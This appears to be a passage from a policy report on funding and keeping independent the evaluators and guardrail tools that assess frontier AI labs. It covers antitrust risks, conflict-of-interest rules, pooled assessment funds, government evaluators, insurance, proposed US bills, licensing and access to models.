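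*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines the main kinds of cooperation between labs and concludes that most safety work would probably survive a legal challenge, but that fear of one might still put labs off.

| What the labs do | Legal risk, on Felstead's analysis |
|---|---|
| Test each other's models or share reports of incidents | Low |
| Share prices or planned release dates | High |
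| Pause separately, without any agreement | Low |
| Let a shared auditor's findings trigger a pause at every lab | Uncertain |
| Sign an agreement to pause | High |
| Pause because the law requires it | None |

With a shared auditor, each lab would sign its own contract with the same evaluator and promise to stop some of its work if the evaluator found a dangerous capability in any lab's model. A court might treat these contracts as an illegal agreement to restrict output, since one lab's failed test would require its competitors to stop work too. Felstead thinks objective tests and an independent auditor would help the labs argue for the more lenient rule of reason. Most of the problem would disappear if the auditor only tested models and published the results, without triggering a pause.

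A pooled fund to pay evaluators also looks fairly safe legally. Anthropic has said it would prefer such a fund to paying Accenture directly. The labs would have to avoid using it to agree on a maximum fee, which could amount to price fixing by buyers, or to shut out an evaluator that had embarrassed one of them. Either would be serious with so few labs in the market. An independent board that chose the evaluators and set the fees would reduce the legal risk and make the evaluators less dependent on any one lab.

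The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already helps. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research and testing under a contract. If labs notify the government, any damages they owe are also limited to the actual loss, instead of triple. According to Felstead, jointly designing red-teaming methods would probably qualify, but an agreement to pause probably wouldn't.

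The act also protects standards bodies, but only if they are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might not qualify if they ran it alone. These conditions seem a sensible safeguard against a small group using its standards to keep out competitors.

Labs can't count on a court to accept safety as an excuse for reducing competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) raised that case as an obstacle to weighing safety against lost competition. Labs are therefore better off arguing that shared tests improve their products than that competition itself is dangerous.

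### Guidance that hasn't arrived

In 2023, Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* asked regulators to explain what safety coordination the law allows. Instead, in December 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. The guidelines had included "safety zones" for groups with no more than 20% of a market, and for joint research that at least three independent efforts could replace. Neither safety zone would have helped the leading labs much, because there are so few of them.

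In February 2026, the DOJ and FTC asked for ideas for new guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The think tank CEI asked them to include a safe harbour for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The comment period closed in late May. In November, most of the antitrust experts in the Chamber of Commerce's survey still wanted guidance, but hardly any wanted Congress to write a special exemption.

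Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff backed a bill in July that would let labs share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). In September, Dario Amodei called for labs to slow down together and for a legal waiver to let them discuss it. His call mixed up the fairly easy question of whether labs may share tests with the much harder one of whether they may agree to develop AI more slowly.

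The response was hostile. Ferguson, speaking personally, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once (Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, says their case relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's remark that a waiver would be needed as evidence that the companies knew the risk.

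That could make labs more nervous about asking for advice, even on harmless projects. The obvious way to get advice is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to sue over a plan. The department can also decline to answer, and Felstead suggests that fear of a refusal may be why no lab had applied. A favourable letter wouldn't stop private lawsuits or bind the department for ever. But if a request covered only a pooled fund for evaluators and didn't mention release dates or a slowdown, the department could answer it without taking a position on the pace of AI.

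## Which funding rules and public institutions could keep tooling available and honest?

Competition law can block a few harmful deals, but it can't fund the retraining of a guardrail or provide evaluators with clients other than the labs they judge. Other policies might, including conflict-of-interest rules, public funding and compulsory audits. Most of these policies concern frontier labs, and people have thought much less about how to keep a bank's guardrail working.

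### Independence rules

Evaluators have begun to write their own rules. In December 2025, METR, SecureBio, Transluce and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum, whose first standard is AEF-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, an evaluator that follows it can't accept pay that depends on the findings and must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a lab. Its reports should state who did the work, what it covered, and how the lab limited access or publication. Anyone who owns shares in the lab, or whose immediate family does, can't take part in the evaluation.

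Brundage and colleagues would add cooling-off periods for people moving between a lab and an organisation that audits it, in either direction. They would also limit the other services an auditor can sell to a lab and create a public register of auditors' affiliations and investments. They would be more lenient than AEF-1 about shares, though. Only the lead auditor would have to own none, and the rest of the team could disclose theirs, because many experts hold shares in labs and can't easily sell them while the lab is private.

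Disclosure takes almost no effort, so evaluators have little reason to wait for a law. Cooling-off periods are harder to adopt because only a few hundred people work full-time on frontier safety assessment at the specialist nonprofits and government institutes. Barring everyone who recently left OpenAI from assessing OpenAI would exclude some of the people who best understand its systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor without such ties.

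A limit on the share of income from any one client would exclude specialist evaluators that rely on labs' fees, but not large firms. In other fields, an auditor's independence typically comes into question when one client supplies 10% or 15% of its fees. An evaluator needs at least seven equal-sized clients to stay under 15%, and there are only about five frontier labs, so such a specialist would break the rule. Accenture is so large that it could earn hundreds of millions from one lab and still comply. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher limit.

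A ban on selling other services would hurt the big firms instead. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* argues that evaluators shouldn't sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. METR would lose nothing under that rule, while a consulting firm might have to give up a much larger business to keep auditing. A regulator would do best to adopt both rules, with the income limit high enough for specialists to survive.

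So far, nobody can enforce any of this. AEF-1 binds only the organisations that choose to follow it, and evaluators run the forum that issued it. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after the Enron scandal. It would be a nonprofit, so it could offer higher salaries than a government agency, but the government would approve its standards. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit, and withdraw the accreditation of firms that did bad work. Several governments could appoint its board, and many board members would come from outside AI and auditing, which would make the body harder to capture.

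The drawback is that a body with such powers requires legislation, which takes time. As a stopgap, Brundage and colleagues want labs, donors, investors and insurers to pay for public reports on the quality of audits, at least every three months. Donors should probably fund the first reports, because lab-funded reports on auditors would raise doubts about their independence.

### If a lab buys an evaluator

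None of these rules settles what should happen to an evaluator's official status if a lab buys it. An Ohio bill comes closest. It would create a voluntary licence for evaluators, which the state could revoke if an evaluator lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. But revocation could take months, during which the lab could present its new employees' reports as independent.

It would be safer for the status to lapse automatically on the day the evaluator agrees to the sale. If it lapsed only when the sale closed, the staff would have spent weeks or months assessing models while knowing who their next employer would be. The evaluator would hand unfinished assessments to someone else and delete other labs' confidential material. Its reports on the buyer from the previous year or so could stay public, with a note about the sale, and a second evaluator could repeat the most important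 tests. The team could still do useful testing inside the lab, as long as nobody described it as independent.

The rule would have to cover more than outright purchases, because a lab could get the same result by hiring most of an evaluator's staff. A test based on voting control would also have missed Meta's non-voting stake in Scale AI. If a security company bought an evaluator, the evaluator could reasonably keep the status for assessing frontier models but not for assessing its new owner's products.

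Investors may object because the rule would make an evaluator less valuable. Its value would fall mainly for a lab that wanted a friendly verdict, and very little for one that wanted good engineers. The more serious problem is that the rule takes away an evaluator's status without providing another evaluator. If a lab bought the only organisation that could test for biological risks, the public would know not to trust its reports but would have nobody else to ask. Only merger law could stop the sale.

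### A shared fund for assessments

Even a scrupulous evaluator has a conflict of interest when the lab it assesses pays it. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that labs pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, mainly data centres and equipment. Leading companies' capital spending then ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid about $10 million to $50 million.

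Six companies paying at those rates would raise between $60 million and $300 million. For comparison, METR raised about $71 million in 2026. The contributions would grow with the industry, so a company that spent $200 billion would owe $100 million.

Capital spending is a poor guide to how much testing a lab needs. A lab that rents its computers may spend little on equipment even if its models are dangerous, while a cloud company builds data centres largely for other customers. Koivula and Tlaie count only spending related to general-purpose AI, which would lead to disputes over which buildings qualify. *Key Institutional Considerations* would base fees on the expected work instead. A lab with several model families, frequent changes and complicated tests would pay more, and small firms would pay less.

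Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum could start it by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund, which a separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran at first. The new fund would set minimum qualifications and approve methods. It would move assessors to a different company after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference.

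It isn't clear that the labs would join. Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled money to paying Accenture directly. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) recommends outside assessments only "where appropriate", as a supplement to the labs' own, which falls well short of agreeing to pay for them every time. If the fund were voluntary, a lab could stop paying after a harsh report.

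A legal trust would only partly solve this. *Key Institutional Considerations* gives the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the Board for six years, but the Board needs Meta to keep adding more.

The paper therefore recommends a compulsory fund. American law already requires public companies to help fund the PCAOB, and since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products. AI companies would likewise pay in advance, and neither they nor the evaluators would have any say in running the fund.

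Evaluators would compete for each assessment by submitting a plan and a price. A committee whose members served fixed terms would discard inadequate plans before comparing prices. The lab could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't choose the evaluator. The fund would pay the evaluator for each completed stage, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults. It would also set aside money for new evaluators, for methods that anyone could reuse, and for repeat tests that neither the labs nor the first evaluator could veto.

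This design has better evidence behind it than most AI policy because it resembles the system that made auditors in Gujarat more truthful. However, frontier AI still has few agreed limits to measure against.

A compulsory fund would also replace dependence on a few labs with dependence on one committee. If its members thought fears of AI escaping human control were overblown, evaluators who disagreed might struggle to get work. Critics already have a similar worry about Coefficient Giving. Donors could reduce the risk by continuing to pay for assessments the committee didn't want.

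### Public evaluators

A government can avoid much of the payment problem by running tests itself. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has substantially less. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, suggests that because there are only about five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a new private industry.

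A rough calculation supports this. Leading labs release a model about every two months, so five labs would release about 30 a year. If each assessment took 30 days, two or three would be in progress at any time. With ten people on each, the government would need about 25 evaluators, plus some spare capacity for weeks when several labs released models at once. Ten is a guess, but even with twenty people on each assessment, the government would need only half as many evaluators as the British institute has technical staff.

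The American government's plan also sets a 30-day limit. In June 2026, an executive order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for giving officials access to models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

Access does little good without staff available to use it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examines a proposal that would make CAISI's tests compulsory before release but wouldn't let CAISI block a model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the lab could release the model anyway. A government could therefore weaken the tests by leaving jobs at CAISI unfilled, without repealing anything.

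Governments have interests too. A government that wants its labs to stay ahead of China's may be reluctant to delay them, and officials can classify an embarrassing result. Brundage and colleagues note that government evaluators seldom publish much, although the British institute publishes more than most. These are good reasons to pay for some outside work as well, so that the public has a second opinion.

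*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to get a test built: government staff build it, the government hires a contractor, an outside group builds it with a grant, or the AI company builds it. The European AI Office already pays for some outside help, through a small contract with METR and technical advice from Epoch AI. Contracts like these give an evaluator a client that isn't a lab, but they would need to be much larger before the evaluator could afford to lose a lab as a client.

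### Paying to keep tools alive

A government that pays for a test can decide what happens to it later. Its contract could require an open licence for the code. If the questions have to stay secret, the evaluator could leave a copy with a public institute, which would keep using the test even if a lab bought the evaluator.

The bank could ask its guardrail vendor for something similar, such as a year's notice before the service closes and a copy of the software to run in the meantime. This would have helped Humanloop's customers, who had less than four weeks' notice. A big bank can insist on such terms more easily than a small business, but a vendor that accepts them for one customer may offer them to others.

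Free tools need money for upkeep. Maintaining one guardrail takes two engineers and computing, estimated earlier at $600,000 a year, so a government could maintain five for $3 million a year, well under a twentieth of UK AISI's budget. UK AISI already maintains Inspect. It also publicises guidance from its foreign partners, including Canadian advice on what evaluators should publish and French advice on what to test first when resources are short. Such guidance costs little to share, and individual evaluators have little reason to write it.

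The main objection to maintenance grants is that they could pay for work a rich owner would have done anyway. A grant for Promptfoo, for instance, would largely subsidise OpenAI. The money should therefore go to tools without a commercial owner, or to a fork after the owner has stopped work, as happened with LLM Guard. Even then, an official has to notice that the tool is being abandoned and find someone who can take over. Agreeing terms with a maintainer in advance would save months, giving fraudsters less time to find new tricks.

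### Could insurers pay for safety research?

Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have more reason than labs to want an accurate assessment. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could charge much less to companies that undergo credible outside evaluations. If a lab paid $20 million a year for insurance, a 15% discount for being assessed would save it $3 million, so it could spend $2 million on the assessment and still save $1 million.

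Research is harder to fund this way because competing insurers can also use the results. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $20 million of research into prompt injection would save insurers $50 million in claims. Five equal insurers would each save $10 million, so none would fund the research alone. A mutual insurer, which is owned by the companies it covers, would save the full $50 million if it covered the whole market, for a net gain of $30 million. Separate insurers could get the same benefit by pooling both claims and research costs.

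Koivula and Tlaie recount a precedent from 1865, when a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed someone. More than 20 business owners responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the organisations that now inspect everything from cars to medical devices.

An AI disaster could cost more than any insurer could pay. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer loses $1 billion whether the disaster costs $2 billion or $2 trillion, so research that reduced the larger disaster to the smaller one would save it nothing. Brundage and colleagues also expect insurance to work mainly for ordinary business uses of AI and much less well for the risks of developing frontier models. A mutual insurer would probably pay for better defences against fake invoices long before it paid for tests of whether a model could help someone make a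 pathogen.

If a few labs owned the mutual, they would again be paying the organization that judges them, and they might prefer low premiums to strict tests. The labs would have less influence if the mutual also admitted banks and other businesses as members, or if it passed some of the risk to outside insurers, who would want to see the evidence themselves.

It is often unclear who would pay for harm that AI causes. Some insurers are starting to exclude it from ordinary policies, and others sell special cover for it. Exclusions often need official approval, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject them quickly. They also want governments to require explicit AI cover when buying from frontier companies. Two of the co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in this. Koivula and Tlaie add that the law has to make developers liable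 for serious harm, since a lab that never has to pay for damage has little use for insurance.

### The rush to hire auditors

Under the nonbinding White House Accord, six companies are due to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, whether or not any of these funding schemes exists. They also committed to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors may start work a month before the standards exist, and Stan points out that the pledges set no date for the auditors to finish.

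Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the work, what counts as independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two labs could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai's company sells such assessments, and the remedies in the article, such as minimum qualifications and accreditation, would suit an established firm. But the objection is sound, because under the Accord as it stands, a lab could hire the firm that designed its safety controls to check whether they work.

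A short deadline favours large consultancies. If each of the six companies wants a team of 30, they will need 180 people in total, while METR has about 35 employees and Apollo Research had between 15 and 20 at the start of 2026. A large consultancy can move hundreds of people from other projects. It already has secure offices, lawyers and professional insurance, and it may well have another contract with the lab. After a year its staff will know the lab's systems and a new auditor would have to start again, so a hurried choice in December could easily last for years.

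The large firms may do some of this work well, especially the compliance checks, and they can survive losing a client. Brundage and colleagues suggest that they bring in specialists as partners or subcontractors. The lead firm could then control what the specialists test and which findings reach the final report, so the specialists should have the right to publish a disagreement.

Lawmakers could also limit the advantage of being first. They could require only a narrow audit to begin with, widen it as more evaluators become available, and make labs change auditors every few years. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends considering rotation to stop evaluators from getting too comfortable with a lab. Rotation would also give newcomers an opening, provided they could stay in business until a lab was due to change auditors.

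Government purchasing is a gentler way to create demand. Brundage and colleagues want public bodies to require audits of the AI they buy, particularly for health and defence. An agency can phase in this rule one contract at a time, but the rule won't apply to labs that don't sell to governments.

### What Europe, the states and Congress want

According to Brundage and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to get independent outside evaluations, including after a model goes on sale, but only if they can find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company following the code complies with the EU's AI Act. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, Meta and the Chinese labs had not signed.

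The exception is sensible, since an unqualified assessor might be worse than none, but it also gives a lab a reason to set its requirements so high that nobody meets them. A public list of qualified evaluators would make that harder, and the code would require more of labs as the list grew.

American states are moving at different speeds. *Key Institutional Considerations* reports that Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028. California will officially designate qualified evaluators but won't require anyone to hire them. Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five approved evaluators. Companies have a reason to volunteer for it because they can use a passing result as supporting evidence in a civil case.

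Three bills in Congress would go further, though none is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| Proposal | Stage | Main source of demand | Who would assess the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026, since revised | As introduced, an assessment every six months for very large developers | Private evaluators with a Commerce Department licence |
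| MONITOR Act | New bill in the Senate | Government approval before an advanced model's release | A new regulator |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Continuous assessment inside AI companies | Government evaluators working there |

The FRONTIER Act would probably do the most for private evaluators. Its sponsors presented the July version as a way to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), but none of the three proposals now overrides stronger state laws. An evaluator might therefore have to satisfy a federal licensing body and several states, another fixed cost that large firms can bear more easily.

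The SAFE AI Act would make the government compete with METR and Apollo Research for the same few hundred people. Most of its measures would start after 18 months, which would at least allow time to train more people. The MONITOR Act could create the worst bottleneck, because a lab would have to wait if the regulator had too few staff. Making the lab wait is safer than letting it release the model when a deadline passes, but it would put the regulator under heavy pressure to approve models quickly.

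### Licences, accreditation and access

A licence is legal permission to do a job, while accreditation is an outside body's confirmation that an organisation can do it well. Under FRONTIER's rules as introduced, an evaluator would need a licence to do the compulsory assessments. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would require no licence, according to The Next Web. More organisations could then compete, but labs could also hire weak ones. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) considers the draft much weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act.

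Licences cost small organisations proportionately more. A licence that cost $1 million a year to get and keep would take a fifth of the income of an evaluator that earns $5 million, but a negligible share of Accenture's. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes lowering the cost by approving organisations for particular kinds of work, so a group of biologists wouldn't have to prove that it could test hacking skills. Brundage and colleagues would also let people without accreditation do limited technical tasks, and they want to train academics, including graduate students, as part-time auditors.

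Access to models probably matters more than either credential. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. A newcomer with a licence can't test anything without access to a model. With a legal right of access, it could compete on the quality of its work and would have much less reason to please the lab.

Labs can fairly reply that every outsider with deep access is another possible leak. Background checks, monitored devices and having evaluators work in the lab's offices reduce that risk. The remaining dispute is over how much access an assessment needs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that this is hard to predict, so a fixed list of required access in a law would soon go out of date.

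*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes an arbitrator instead. A lab that objected to a request would suggest an alternative, such as letting the evaluator read a sensitive file on site, and the arbitrator would make a binding decision. If important evidence were still missing, the evaluator could report that it could not reach a conclusion, so a lab could not pass by withholding information.

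A right of access would make a licence much more valuable, which would give established evaluators a reason to lobby for stricter licensing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* describes an auditing field already concentrated in well-resourced places, with few evaluators from poorer countries. Stricter licensing could add a legal barrier to the lack of money that already keeps such evaluators out. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest introducing outside evaluators to AI companies. This would help some newcomers without creating a legal privilege, but the companies could still refuse.

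Small evaluators may also fear that a lab will sue them over a damaging report. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would have protected licensed evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That seems too generous, because an evaluator that was merely careless could not be sued. Brundage and colleagues would protect only evaluators that had followed established good practice.

### Matching policies to risks

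These policies can work against each other. Strict conflict-of-interest rules reduce the number of qualified evaluators just as compulsory audits increase the demand for them, so funding for training evaluators should come first. Pooled funding should also start early, because once labs have signed long contracts with auditors they chose themselves, both sides will have a reason to oppose a fund that would assign auditors to labs.

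| Policy | Unavailable | Biased | Unmaintained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and limits on conflicts of interest | Strict rules may shrink the supply | Helps if someone enforces the rules | No effect |
| Automatic loss of status after a sale to a lab | May remove a scarce evaluator | Stops the lab from calling its own tests independent | No effect |
| Compulsory pooled fund | Helps new evaluators get started | Helps a lot, but one committee gains influence over all of them | Helps if part of the money pays for new tests |
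| Public evaluators | Provide some capacity while their budgets last | Remove the labs' money but add political pressure | Help if governments keep paying for updates |
| Open licences or deposited copies | Keep a usable version after a sale | Help if outsiders check the code | Let others do the work but don't pay for it |
| Maintenance grants | Keep free substitutes working | Little effect | Help the most |
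| Mutual insurance | Little effect | Rewards accuracy, unless labs control the insurer | Pays for research on ordinary failures |
| Compulsory audits | Attract suppliers, but a rush favours large firms | Little help if labs choose the auditors | Bring in income that could pay for updates |
| Licences and accreditation | May keep newcomers out | Let a regulator remove dishonest evaluators | Help if renewal requires current methods |
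| Guaranteed model access | Lets more evaluators test unreleased models | Removes much of the labs' power to punish criticism | No direct effect |
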